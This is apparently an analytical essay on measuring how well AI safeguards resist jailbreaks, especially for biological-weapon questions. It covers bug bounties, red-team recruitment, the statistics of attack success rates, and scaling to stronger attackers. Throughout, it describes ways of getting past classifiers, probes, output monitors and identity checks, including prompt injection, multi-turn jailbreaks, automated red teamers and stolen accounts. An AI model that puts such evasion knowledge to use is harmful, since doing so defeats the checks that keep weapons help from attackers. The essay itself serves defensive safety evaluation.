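OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list from ten questions to five. This made the prize easier to win, so an unclaimed prize would be somewhat better evidence about those five questions, but the test covered less of biology. OpenAI still required a single prompt to work on all five from a fresh chat without triggering its moderation system. An attacker has no such restriction and can use a different trick for each question.

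### Anthropic's bug bounty

As Anthropic described it in February 2026, its programme runs through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties. Anthropic approves the participants, who sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of the model. They may use it only to seek answers to eight harmful biological questions that the classifiers would normally block. Software grades how informative the answers are. A new universal jailbreak earns the maximum of $45,000, and smaller payments for less universal ones encourage people to keep taking part. Since May 2025 the programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic also generally runs a dedicated bounty before a major change to its classifiers.

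This group probably has more jailbreaking skill, motivation and time than a lone novice. It also resembles the hobbyists who post jailbreaks online for fun or reputation. Public jailbreaks are the route that worries Anthropic most, so it makes sense to pay people who might otherwise have posted one, even if none of them behaves like a terrorist.

However, the non-disclosure agreement may drive these people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that capable testers may already be refusing to take part because they can't publish their findings, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem, and because they haven't seen Anthropic's grading rules. Many jailbreakers post their discoveries on social media instead. The evidence that good testers are leaving is mainly critical comments on an internet forum about OpenAI's similar programme. Both writers also have a stake, because Barton-Cooper has had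 trouble reporting jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But even a small loss would matter, because the people who most want to publish are the ones whose jailbreaks a novice is most likely to find.

Anthropic has tried different terms for jailbreaks related to computer attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a scheme for reporting these jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The scheme doesn't pay, so comparing it with the biology programme can't show whether a paid biology programme without a non-disclosure agreement would attract better people.

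The bounty leaves out most of the other attackers in Anthropic's threat model. An expert-backed team would bring biological knowledge that participants don't need, since Anthropic supplies the questions. A group with a key stolen from a customer would not have to defeat the classifiers. The bounty also doesn't show whether Anthropic would notice attackers and close their accounts, because participants have permission to attack.

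Criminals have little reason to apply to a programme that would require them to hand over their methods. WDBO reported that the misuse Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and unnamed people attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, trains its members in jailbreaking.

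Anthropic monitors whether the bounty is attracting the right people by counting active participants and paying outside firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets. If buyers there paid more than the bounty, Anthropic would have reason to think that some of the best jailbreaks were being sold to them instead.

### What testers may not do

Even if a developer could hire anyone it liked, its testers would still differ from attackers in some ways. Testers can lawfully read public forums and, in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, spend their budget on jailbreaks that others are selling. But a responsible developer can't ask them to buy hijacked accounts, forge identity documents or use a key stolen from a customer.

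The rules also discourage people who have not joined a programme. Looking for harmful answers breaks developers' terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the legal protections for ordinary security research may not apply. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* describes a public scheme that excludes jailbreaks and directs people to the company's occasional private campaigns. These restrictions may keep away a careful expert without an invitation, but they are unlikely to deter an attacker who already intends to break more serious laws.

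In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a separate team tests the identity checks using only legal means, and experts then adjust the result for the illegal methods the team couldn't try. The developer needs to do this only once for each set of identity checks, and may be able to use existing studies.

The adjustment can cut the measured protection nearly in half. Suppose a tester spends 50 hours getting a set of requests answered and would have lost five accounts along the way. If the other team takes ten hours to replace each account legally, the total evasion time is 100 hours. If experts think a criminal could buy each account in one hour, the total falls to 55 hours, based on an estimate that nobody tested.

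Anyone who adds up separate results also assumes that an attacker's methods stay the same when accounts become easy to get. Someone with a hundred stolen accounts could spread requests among them so that none looked suspicious, or could use a crude jailbreak that gets an account banned after two questions. The main red team would have avoided that jailbreak because it would have lost them too many accounts, so the evaluation might not show how well it works. To catch stolen customer keys, Anthropic pays firms to watch for leaks, particularly from organisations exempt from its classifiers, but it learns only of the leaks those firms find.

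Developers often do less than Clymer and colleagues propose. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations mostly examine safeguards on the model and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. It recommends evaluating each major way of offering a model separately, since safeguards may differ between platforms. Automated red teams can imitate some stronger attackers, but the legal limits on testing identity checks still apply.

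### Overfitting to the red team

If a developer fixes whatever its testers find, its safeguards may overfit, stopping those testers but not other people. Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding the developer to train its safeguards on red-team attacks, except through the same patching process it would use after release.

Anthropic's bounty allows the company to train on participants' attempts. That is a good way to improve the classifiers, but it makes the same participants' later failures less informative. In 2025, Anthropic reported a sharp fall in successful attacks after training a classifier on earlier ones. This result has a similar limitation because the attacks used for training and testing came from the same red-teaming data.

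Anthropic reports that training classifiers against one category of jailbreak can protect against categories they have never seen, and many of the jailbreaks it knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses. The benefit depends on how varied the training attacks are, and a red team can have a high success rate without producing varied attacks.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *PIPETTE* with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as an email or web page that an AI system reads while working for an innocent user. They ran two automated red teams, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small models on 560 training tasks. Against one model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attack texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

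The researchers then trained copies of the model to resist each set of attacks and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attack methods. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks did worse. The most effective unfamiliar method defeated it on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. He and colleagues think PISmith had found a few effective tricks and reused them across many tasks, so more of its successful attacks taught the model little.

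They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and the more successful red team produced the weaker defence in three of the four combinations. But there were only 40 tasks, so the large gap is 19 successful attacks against 11, and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a higher success rate does not ensure a better defence, but poor evidence that it usually leads to a worse one. It also used small models and automated attackers, and it tested prompt injection, which differs from jailbreaking because the user is not the attacker.

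The explanation could still apply to people. A tester who earns money for each answer has the same reason to reuse a trick that works. Anthropic's top payment is for novel jailbreaks, which should help, but a developer has to judge novelty by how an attack works. Earlier automated red teams earned rewards for varied wording by rephrasing the same attack. He et al. instead rewarded successful attacks that previously discovered strategies could not explain. After three models were trained on the results, new attacks that adapted to the models' responses succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on one set of tasks.

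A developer can check whether its safeguards are overfitted to past red-teamers by bringing in people who have never attacked its system. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a programme that began with researchers from the company's previous one. Returning researchers have experience, but the developer may already have adjusted the safeguards to block their attacks. If newcomers of similar skill get through faster, the safeguards are probably overfitted to the returning researchers' methods.

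## Reading an attack success rate

To check whether newcomers get past the safeguards more easily than returning researchers, a developer has to compare the two groups' attack success rates. The comparison can mislead even if both groups attacked the same model, because one group's rate might be the share of messages that worked, while the other's might be the share of people who eventually got an answer.

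### Attempts, people and models

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker covers 4,508 red teamers, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. But 1,179 of them (26%) succeeded at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, so even a poor method had many chances to work.

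Counting by model can give an even higher figure. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes Gray Swan's tests of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as posting on social media. Zou reports a 100% attack success rate, but also one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded against every model at least once, though NIST also found differences between the models. After that many attempts, a 100% rate by model is unsurprising, and a buyer could not use it to choose between models.

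The right count depends on what the developer wants to claim. If a few suspicious messages get an account banned, the rate per attempt helps estimate how many accounts an attacker would use up. To claim that most novices will give up without an answer, the developer needs the rate per person within a stated time limit.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its underlying quantity accurately.

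Their main example is a study that compared two ways of attacking Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. One method searches for text to add to a request, and the other varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The study reported success rates of 31% for the first method and 89% for the second, and concluded that the second was more effective. However, it took one response per request for the first method and 392 for the second (eight from each of 49 settings), then used the most promising of the 392.

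This difference in counting could explain much of the gap. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the first method 392 tries as well.

They also tested how well repeating a request would work without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests from another study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that made the replies more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of those jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the request.

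Researchers sometimes choose a generous rule on purpose. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) counts a request as broken if any of six automated attacks works, which gives an upper bound on what those attacks can do. This kind of rule suits an attacker who needs an answer only once. Gray Swan used a strict rule in one contest, counting an attack only if it worked in every test case, which suits an attacker who needs a dependable method. About 7% of submissions passed, and more would have passed if a single success had been enough.

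In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The more recent figure of 2.8% is lower, but this doesn't show that safeguards have improved, because the contests used different models and may have had different participants.

### Requests and judges

A high success rate may mean only that the requests were harmless. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to break AI companies' rules, and models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. But the list included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, the researchers thought one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. A list of weapons questions would have the same problem if it asked for facts found in a school textbook.

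Someone also has to decide which replies count as successes. For large tests this is usually another AI model, and its mistakes change the result in a predictable way:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of replies correctly for both. It catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 46%. It catches 90% of successful attacks on the second and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on it. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but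 rarely made that error with other models.

False alarms matter more when safeguards are good. If the true success rate is 1%, and a judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 3% of failures, the measured rate is about 3.9%, and about three quarters of the recorded successes are false alarms. A developer can easily fix this by having experts read the few replies the judge flags. Finding the successes it missed is harder, because they are mixed in with thousands of refusals.

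### No successes in 300 attempts

Even if every red-team attempt fails, the true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose red teamers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make it even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per attempt. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

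An upper bound of 1% applies to a single try. If the rate really is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 tries, the same number that produced no successes in the developer's test, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The 95% is a pessimistic case that the test can't rule out, not a forecast. At a true rate of 0.1%, the second attacker's chance of success would be 26%, and at 0.01% it would be 3%. Seeing 300 failures would be unsurprising at either rate, so the test can't distinguish between them. To be equally confident that the second attacker's chance was no more than 5%, the developer would need about 17,500 failed attempts in a row.

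The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten testers might each try 30 small variations on one idea of their own, and if a tester's idea is bad, all 30 will fail. In the worst case, the developer learns only as much as it would from ten attempts, and ten failures give an upper bound of 26%.

#### When some requests are easier than others

So far every request has had the same chance of success. Suppose instead that half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but after 300 tries at each request, an attacker will have answers to nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the total. If every request had a 1% chance per try, the attacker would have answers to about 95%.

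The difference is much larger for someone who needs several answers. Suppose an attacker needs eight specific answers and can try 300 times for each. If every request has a 1% chance of success per try, the attacker has a 67% chance of getting all eight. If half the requests are impossible but the average is still 1%, and the eight are a random selection, the chance falls to about 0.4%. But if the attacker can choose a route that needs answers only from the easier half, it rises to 98%. A developer who knows only the average can't tell which of these cases applies, so it should also record the results for each request.

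Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings made the replies more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which was enough to produce a success over 49 tries.

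### Attackers outside the sample

A confidence interval indicates how much the attack success rate might change if the developer repeated the test with other people recruited in the same way. It can't account for attackers who would never have been recruited, such as a criminal with stolen accounts or a specialist who refuses to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Suppose ordinary contractors succeed on 1% of attempts and specialist jailbreakers on 10%. If the developer collects 30,000 independent attempts from contractors, it will get a confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.1%. The interval is correct for contractors, but the specialists' rate is about nine times its upper end. Collecting more attempts from contractors would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the specialists' rate.

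To apply the result to specialists, the developer needs evidence of how they compare with the contractors, which statistics from the contractors' attempts can't provide. For example, the developer could have both groups attack an older model and measure how much better the specialists do.

The safeguards can change too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the same model's scores change from day to day, and takes this as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards. Reports of a success rate therefore need to include the test date as well as a description of the testers.

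### A test with 127 paid workers

Some tests use a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to test every model the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index that includes a test of whether models still refuse when requests use common adversarial techniques. But a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else, and a fixed set leaves out those later attempts.

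Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI tested the same model with both fixed and adaptive attacks in *IH-Challenge* (2026). They had trained a version of GPT-5 Mini to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions take priority over a user's. For example, if the developer tells the model never to reveal a PIN, it should keep the PIN secret however the user asks.

The model resisted 44% of the attacks in one of OpenAI's fixed sets of prompt injections before training, and all of them afterwards. The researchers then trained another AI model to attack it on tasks like the one with the PIN, rewarding each success. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, so the perfect score on the fixed set was not evidence that the model could resist an attacker who kept learning.

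An output monitor, which checks each reply for violations, gave the trained model little extra protection against fixed attacks and made it less useful, but it slowed the learning attacker's progress considerably. A developer that had tested only with fixed attacks might have decided that the monitor wasn't worth keeping.

Guo and colleagues also recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from high school to a doctorate. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task, and could keep refining an attack after it failed. Computer code checked whether an attack had worked, which avoided many of the problems with AI judges. Each combination had a bounty, usually $510, which the successful workers shared.

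| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped. Success per task fell by about two thirds even though workers made 52 attempts per task instead of 33. The benefit of the monitor is less certain. The rates of 11.7% and 7.1% correspond to about 31 and 19 successes, and chance alone could plausibly produce a difference of that size. Workers also made fewer attempts per task when the monitor was on, so some of the fall may have come from people giving up sooner.

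The rate per attempt is a poor guide to the rate per task here. If every attempt on the trained model had the same 0.4% chance of success, a worker who made 52 attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time, but the actual figure was 11.7%. Large differences in the chance of success between tasks or workers would tend to produce a gap in this direction, but differences in the number of attempts workers made could also produce it.

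These results are good evidence about how similar workers would do on similar tasks for similar pay. They also suggest that the training would make the model harder for other people to manipulate, since it held up against humans who could adapt. But they don't provide a success rate for weapons questions, because the tasks involved things such as banned words and secret passwords. The researchers avoided the usual jailbreaks because code can't grade them reliably.

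The workers were not chosen for jailbreaking skill, and the bounty discouraged them from helping each other because anyone who shared a method would have had to split the money with more people. Guo and colleagues wanted this, because sharing would have made individuals look more capable than they were. Real attackers do share methods, so an equally skilled group outside the test could succeed more often than these workers did.

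### Gray Swan's 3% and Cisco's 88%

Two sets of published results from 2026 seem to disagree badly about how well safeguards work. Gray Swan's tracker measures "chance of a break within one attempt" for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The newest models on it, as of early December, had low rates:

| Model | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 2.9% | 1.4% |
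| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 6.2% | 5.7% |

In May, Conley and Chang (2026) published *Proprietary Problems*, which tested 15 models for Cisco and found attack success rates of up to 88% in conversations over several turns. In July, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put the 88% in its headline, which gives the impression that attackers got answers to 88% of questions about biological weapons.

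The 88% rate is for one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the rate was 43%, and the lowest rate for any of the 15 models was 8%. The requests covered a wide range of subjects, including murder, branded content and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Across all the models, success rates ranged from 4% for bomb threats to 61% for murder. Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how often such failures happen in the real world.

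Cisco also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a company might add to a finished product. If a developer relies on classifiers to block weapons questions, its model could have a high attack success rate in this kind of test and a much lower one in the public chatbot. None of the three models in the Gray Swan table was among Cisco's 15, which included older ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

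The results don't conflict, because they come from tests of different models, requests and attacks. Even if all of these were the same, the results would not necessarily conflict, because an attacker can try repeatedly. With a 2.9% chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker would need only about 72 attempts to have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

The number of turns does not explain the whole difference. Gray Swan's weapons tests also include attacks over several turns, and in Cisco's results a longer conversation did not always help the attacker. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% over several turns, but the rate against Amazon's Nova Lite fell from about 64% to 29%. An attacker with several turns could always start with the single prompt, so extra turns alone shouldn't lower the chance of eventual success. The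 fall suggests that the two tests also differed in their prompts or in how they counted an attack. Cisco concludes that a single-turn rate does not reliably predict what happens when attackers can adapt, which is a safer conclusion than that extra turns make every model easier to break.

An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt in its contests. If its weapons tests count whole conversations instead, a rate of 2.9% indicates a stronger defence than the same rate per message. Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation on average, so their 88% success rate is not the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

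*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. Some testers now report a cost in place of a percentage. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes testing four models under identical conditions. The attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

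## Extrapolating to attackers with more time, skill, computing power or numbers

A success rate of 3%, or a cost of $300 to break a model, describes what the people and programs in one test achieved with the resources they had. Developers also need to know about attackers with more resources, such as someone who tries 100,000 times instead of 1,000, a more skilled jailbreaker, a group with a rented computing cluster, or the millions of people who use a public chatbot. Researchers have measured how success changes with some of these resources over a limited range. They understand the effect of repeated attempts best, have a few scattered results for computing power, and rely mostly on arithmetic for the number of attackers.

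### More attempts

If every harmful request had the same chance of getting an answer on each try, the effect of extra attempts would be easy to calculate. An attacker who got answers to 30% of requests with 100 tries at each would get answers to 97% with 1,000 tries at each.

Real curves climb more slowly. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, cite work by Hughes and colleagues that found a power law:

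−log(share of requests answered) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries per request, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same fraction. If 100 tries get answers to 30% of requests and 1,000 tries get answers to 50%, the formula gives 67% for 10,000 tries and 79% for 100,000.

The curve flattens because an attacker soon gets answers to the easy requests, and the remaining ones have smaller and smaller chances of success per try. The constants therefore depend on the list of requests, so a developer can't reuse them for a different list.

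A developer that has seen no successes at all has no curve to extend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring how close each prompt came to working. They call the share of replies to a prompt that are harmful its elicitation probability. A prompt that almost always gets a refusal may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The researchers then estimate how high this probability would be for the most effective prompt in a much larger set:

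1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n. The top prompt among n should score about ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which corresponds to a probability of p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

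The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods. It means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have at least a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the top 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 prompts will work about 0.2% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

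Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared it with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). However, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they usually erred towards caution.

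Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate it without generating thousands of replies. In a smaller test, they generated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term, which is closer to detecting a real jailbreak. The average error was lower, at a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). This may be partly because the method can't detect very small probabilities, which leaves less room for large errors.

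The method helps predict how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts of a kind the developer has already tested. It assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones and attackers don't adapt. A jailbreaker who reads a refusal and changes approach breaks both assumptions. Jones and colleagues leave the effect of such changes to later work.

### More skill

Human jailbreakers' skill is hard to score, so Panfilov and colleagues used AI models as both attackers and targets. They removed the safety training from 22 models to make them willing to attack, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs using four automated methods that imitate human jailbreakers. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured every model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

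Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, and the relationship was close to a straight line. For each target, the researchers also fitted a curve based on the capability gap, which is the difference between the attacker's and the target's exam scores after conversion to log-odds:

log(s / (1 − s)) = k × gap + c

In this formula, which gives an S-shaped curve, s is the attack success rate, and k and c are constants for that target. The same improvement in the attacker that raises s from 5% to 10% would raise it from 50% to 68%, so a low success rate against today's attackers could climb increasingly fast as they improve. Success falls steeply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

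The curve for one family of open-weight models, Qwen2.5, closely matched results against OpenAI and Google models that weren't used to fit it. But four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues think heavy safety training explains this. If so, two models with the same exam score can have very different defences, and a developer can't use the gap alone to predict how well its own model will resist jailbreaking.

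Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. No humans took part, and they represented a human as an attacker scoring 89.8% on the exam. An exam score seems a poor measure of jailbreaking skill, especially since the models' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences than in science and engineering.

Evidence from human attackers points the other way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a science exam with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, attributed the large improvements in safeguards to companies' investment in classifiers and training, not to smarter models.

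The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and attacks. For a hosted model with classifiers, I expect the institute's result to be the better guide, since Panfilov and colleagues studied models without classifiers. Their finding about attackers is more useful, because a developer may leave a model unchanged for a year while better open-weight models appear, which anyone can use to attack it. A test that uses only the attack models available at release will then understate the risk.

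### More computing power

An attacker with more computing power can make more attempts, choose them more carefully, or train a model to carry out attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took the third approach, training an automated red teamer against a varied group of models while training those models to resist it. OpenAI did this on a very large scale, using roughly as much computing power as it does for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent commercial models.

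GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares it with human red teamers on scenarios from a public contest. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers.

Special training accounts for only part of this difference. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI used as a starting point for GPT-Red, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. On a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued. A developer that tests only easy targets could therefore miss most of the benefit an attacker gets from extra training.

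Google DeepMind's results were much less dramatic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. An AI attacker rewrote harmful requests to get past the probe. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the probe and the reply was at least as harmful as one from a model without safety training. The researchers then improved the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly revises the best solutions so far. The success rate for a single try rose from 20% to 26%.

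Simply trying again might have helped more. If every request were equally hard and the tries were independent, two tries with a 20% chance of success each would give a 36% chance of at least one success. Kramár and colleagues found that repeating the first try also worked better than letting the attacker learn from its failures over up to ten turns. But in Wallace and colleagues' test of a different attacker, revising attacks worked better than making the same number of independent tries, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

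Differences in the feedback the attackers received may explain the disagreement. In the OpenAI test, the attacker could see the target's behaviour, the probability of each word in its output, and comments from AI judges. In the Google test, the attacker learned from its earlier attempts and whether they had succeeded. Someone attacking a public chatbot sees its replies but usually not the word probabilities, so OpenAI's result may overstate what that person would gain from revising an attack.

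Mistakes in the test can also matter more when the attacker has more computing power. Some of AlphaEvolve's early "successes" came from crashing the server, because the researchers had counted a missing reply as a success. They changed the scoring rule, but a developer that missed such a mistake could conclude that extra computing power had made the attacker much stronger.

Developers can also use computing power for defence. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red's average success rate in a similar version of the contest fell below 4%. But Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work by Howe and colleagues in which attackers gained more than defenders from additional computing power, so a developer can't assume that using more for defence will offset an attacker's increase.

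The rise from 20% to 26% and the gap between 13% and 84% come from different attacks on different systems, so they don't form a single trend. They also don't show how much an attacker with ten times the computing power would gain on weapons questions. GPT-Red had less training on that kind of jailbreak. A developer can run the strongest automated attacker its budget allows, but it has no reliable formula for predicting the success rate of an attacker with a larger budget.

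### More people

Even if no attacker is more capable than the red team, far more people look for jailbreaks in a public model. If each of n people independently has a chance p of finding one, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 100 testers with a 1% chance each, this is about 63%. For 10,000 users with a 0.1% chance each, it is over 99.99%, even though each user is ten times less likely to succeed than a tester. If each user's chance were only 0.01%, a hundredth of a tester's, the probability would still be about 63%.

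The answer depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure for ordinary users because most of them never try to jailbreak the model. Skill is also likely to be very uneven. If ten of the 10,000 users have a 10% chance each and the others have none, there is still a 65% chance somebody finds a jailbreak. But if the developer picks 100 of these users at random to test the model, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten will be among them, and the testers will then find nothing however long they try. Recruiting skilled jailbreakers reduces this problem, as long as the developer can recognise them.

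The calculation also assumes that people work independently. Users who read the same forums will try many of the same ideas, so 10,000 of them may discover no more than a much smaller group with varied approaches.

Most people who find a jailbreak have no interest in weapons, so a discovery adds little risk unless others can copy it. In the example with 10,000 users and a 0.1% chance each, about ten people would find a jailbreak. If one finder in ten, on average, posts the method in a form that others can use, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. An attacker would then only need to find the post and use the method before the developer fixes the problem.

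Copying also makes attackers succeed or fail together. Suppose there are 20 would-be attackers, each with a 5% chance of finding a private jailbreak. On average one gets through, and usually at least one does. Now suppose that none can find a jailbreak, but there is a 5% chance that somebody else posts one and all 20 copy it. The average is still one, but 95% of the time nobody gets through. A long period without misuse would be weak evidence of safety in the second case.

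A developer therefore needs separate estimates for finding a jailbreak and for copying one. More red teaming can reduce the chance that an outsider finds a jailbreak first, and faster patching gives others less time to copy it.

### Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed test that Anthropic ran on an early set of classifiers before inviting the public to attack a later version. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It then invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

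None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions. One had seemed to, but Anthropic found that a programming error had let the model write up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged its output. Many of the better reports also gained points by exploiting the grading, for example with long answers that weren't very useful. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unsafeguarded model gave, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all their reports combined.

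The public challenge in 2025 had a different outcome:

| | Closed test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active testers | 339 people who passed the first question |
| Time | About 4,720 hours in total, or 26 per active tester | About 50 hours for each of the four who finished |
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later classifiers |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
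| Feedback | Mostly one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Repeated grading, with at least 40 rounds to pass the sixth question |
| Outcome | No report answered every question | Four people answered every question |

Chance could explain some of the gap. If each of the 183 testers in the closed test had the public challenge's 1.2% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail is 11%. The public challenge's true success rate was lower than 1.2%, because the count of 339 excludes everyone who failed the first question. At that lower rate, the probability that all 183 would fail is higher than 11%.

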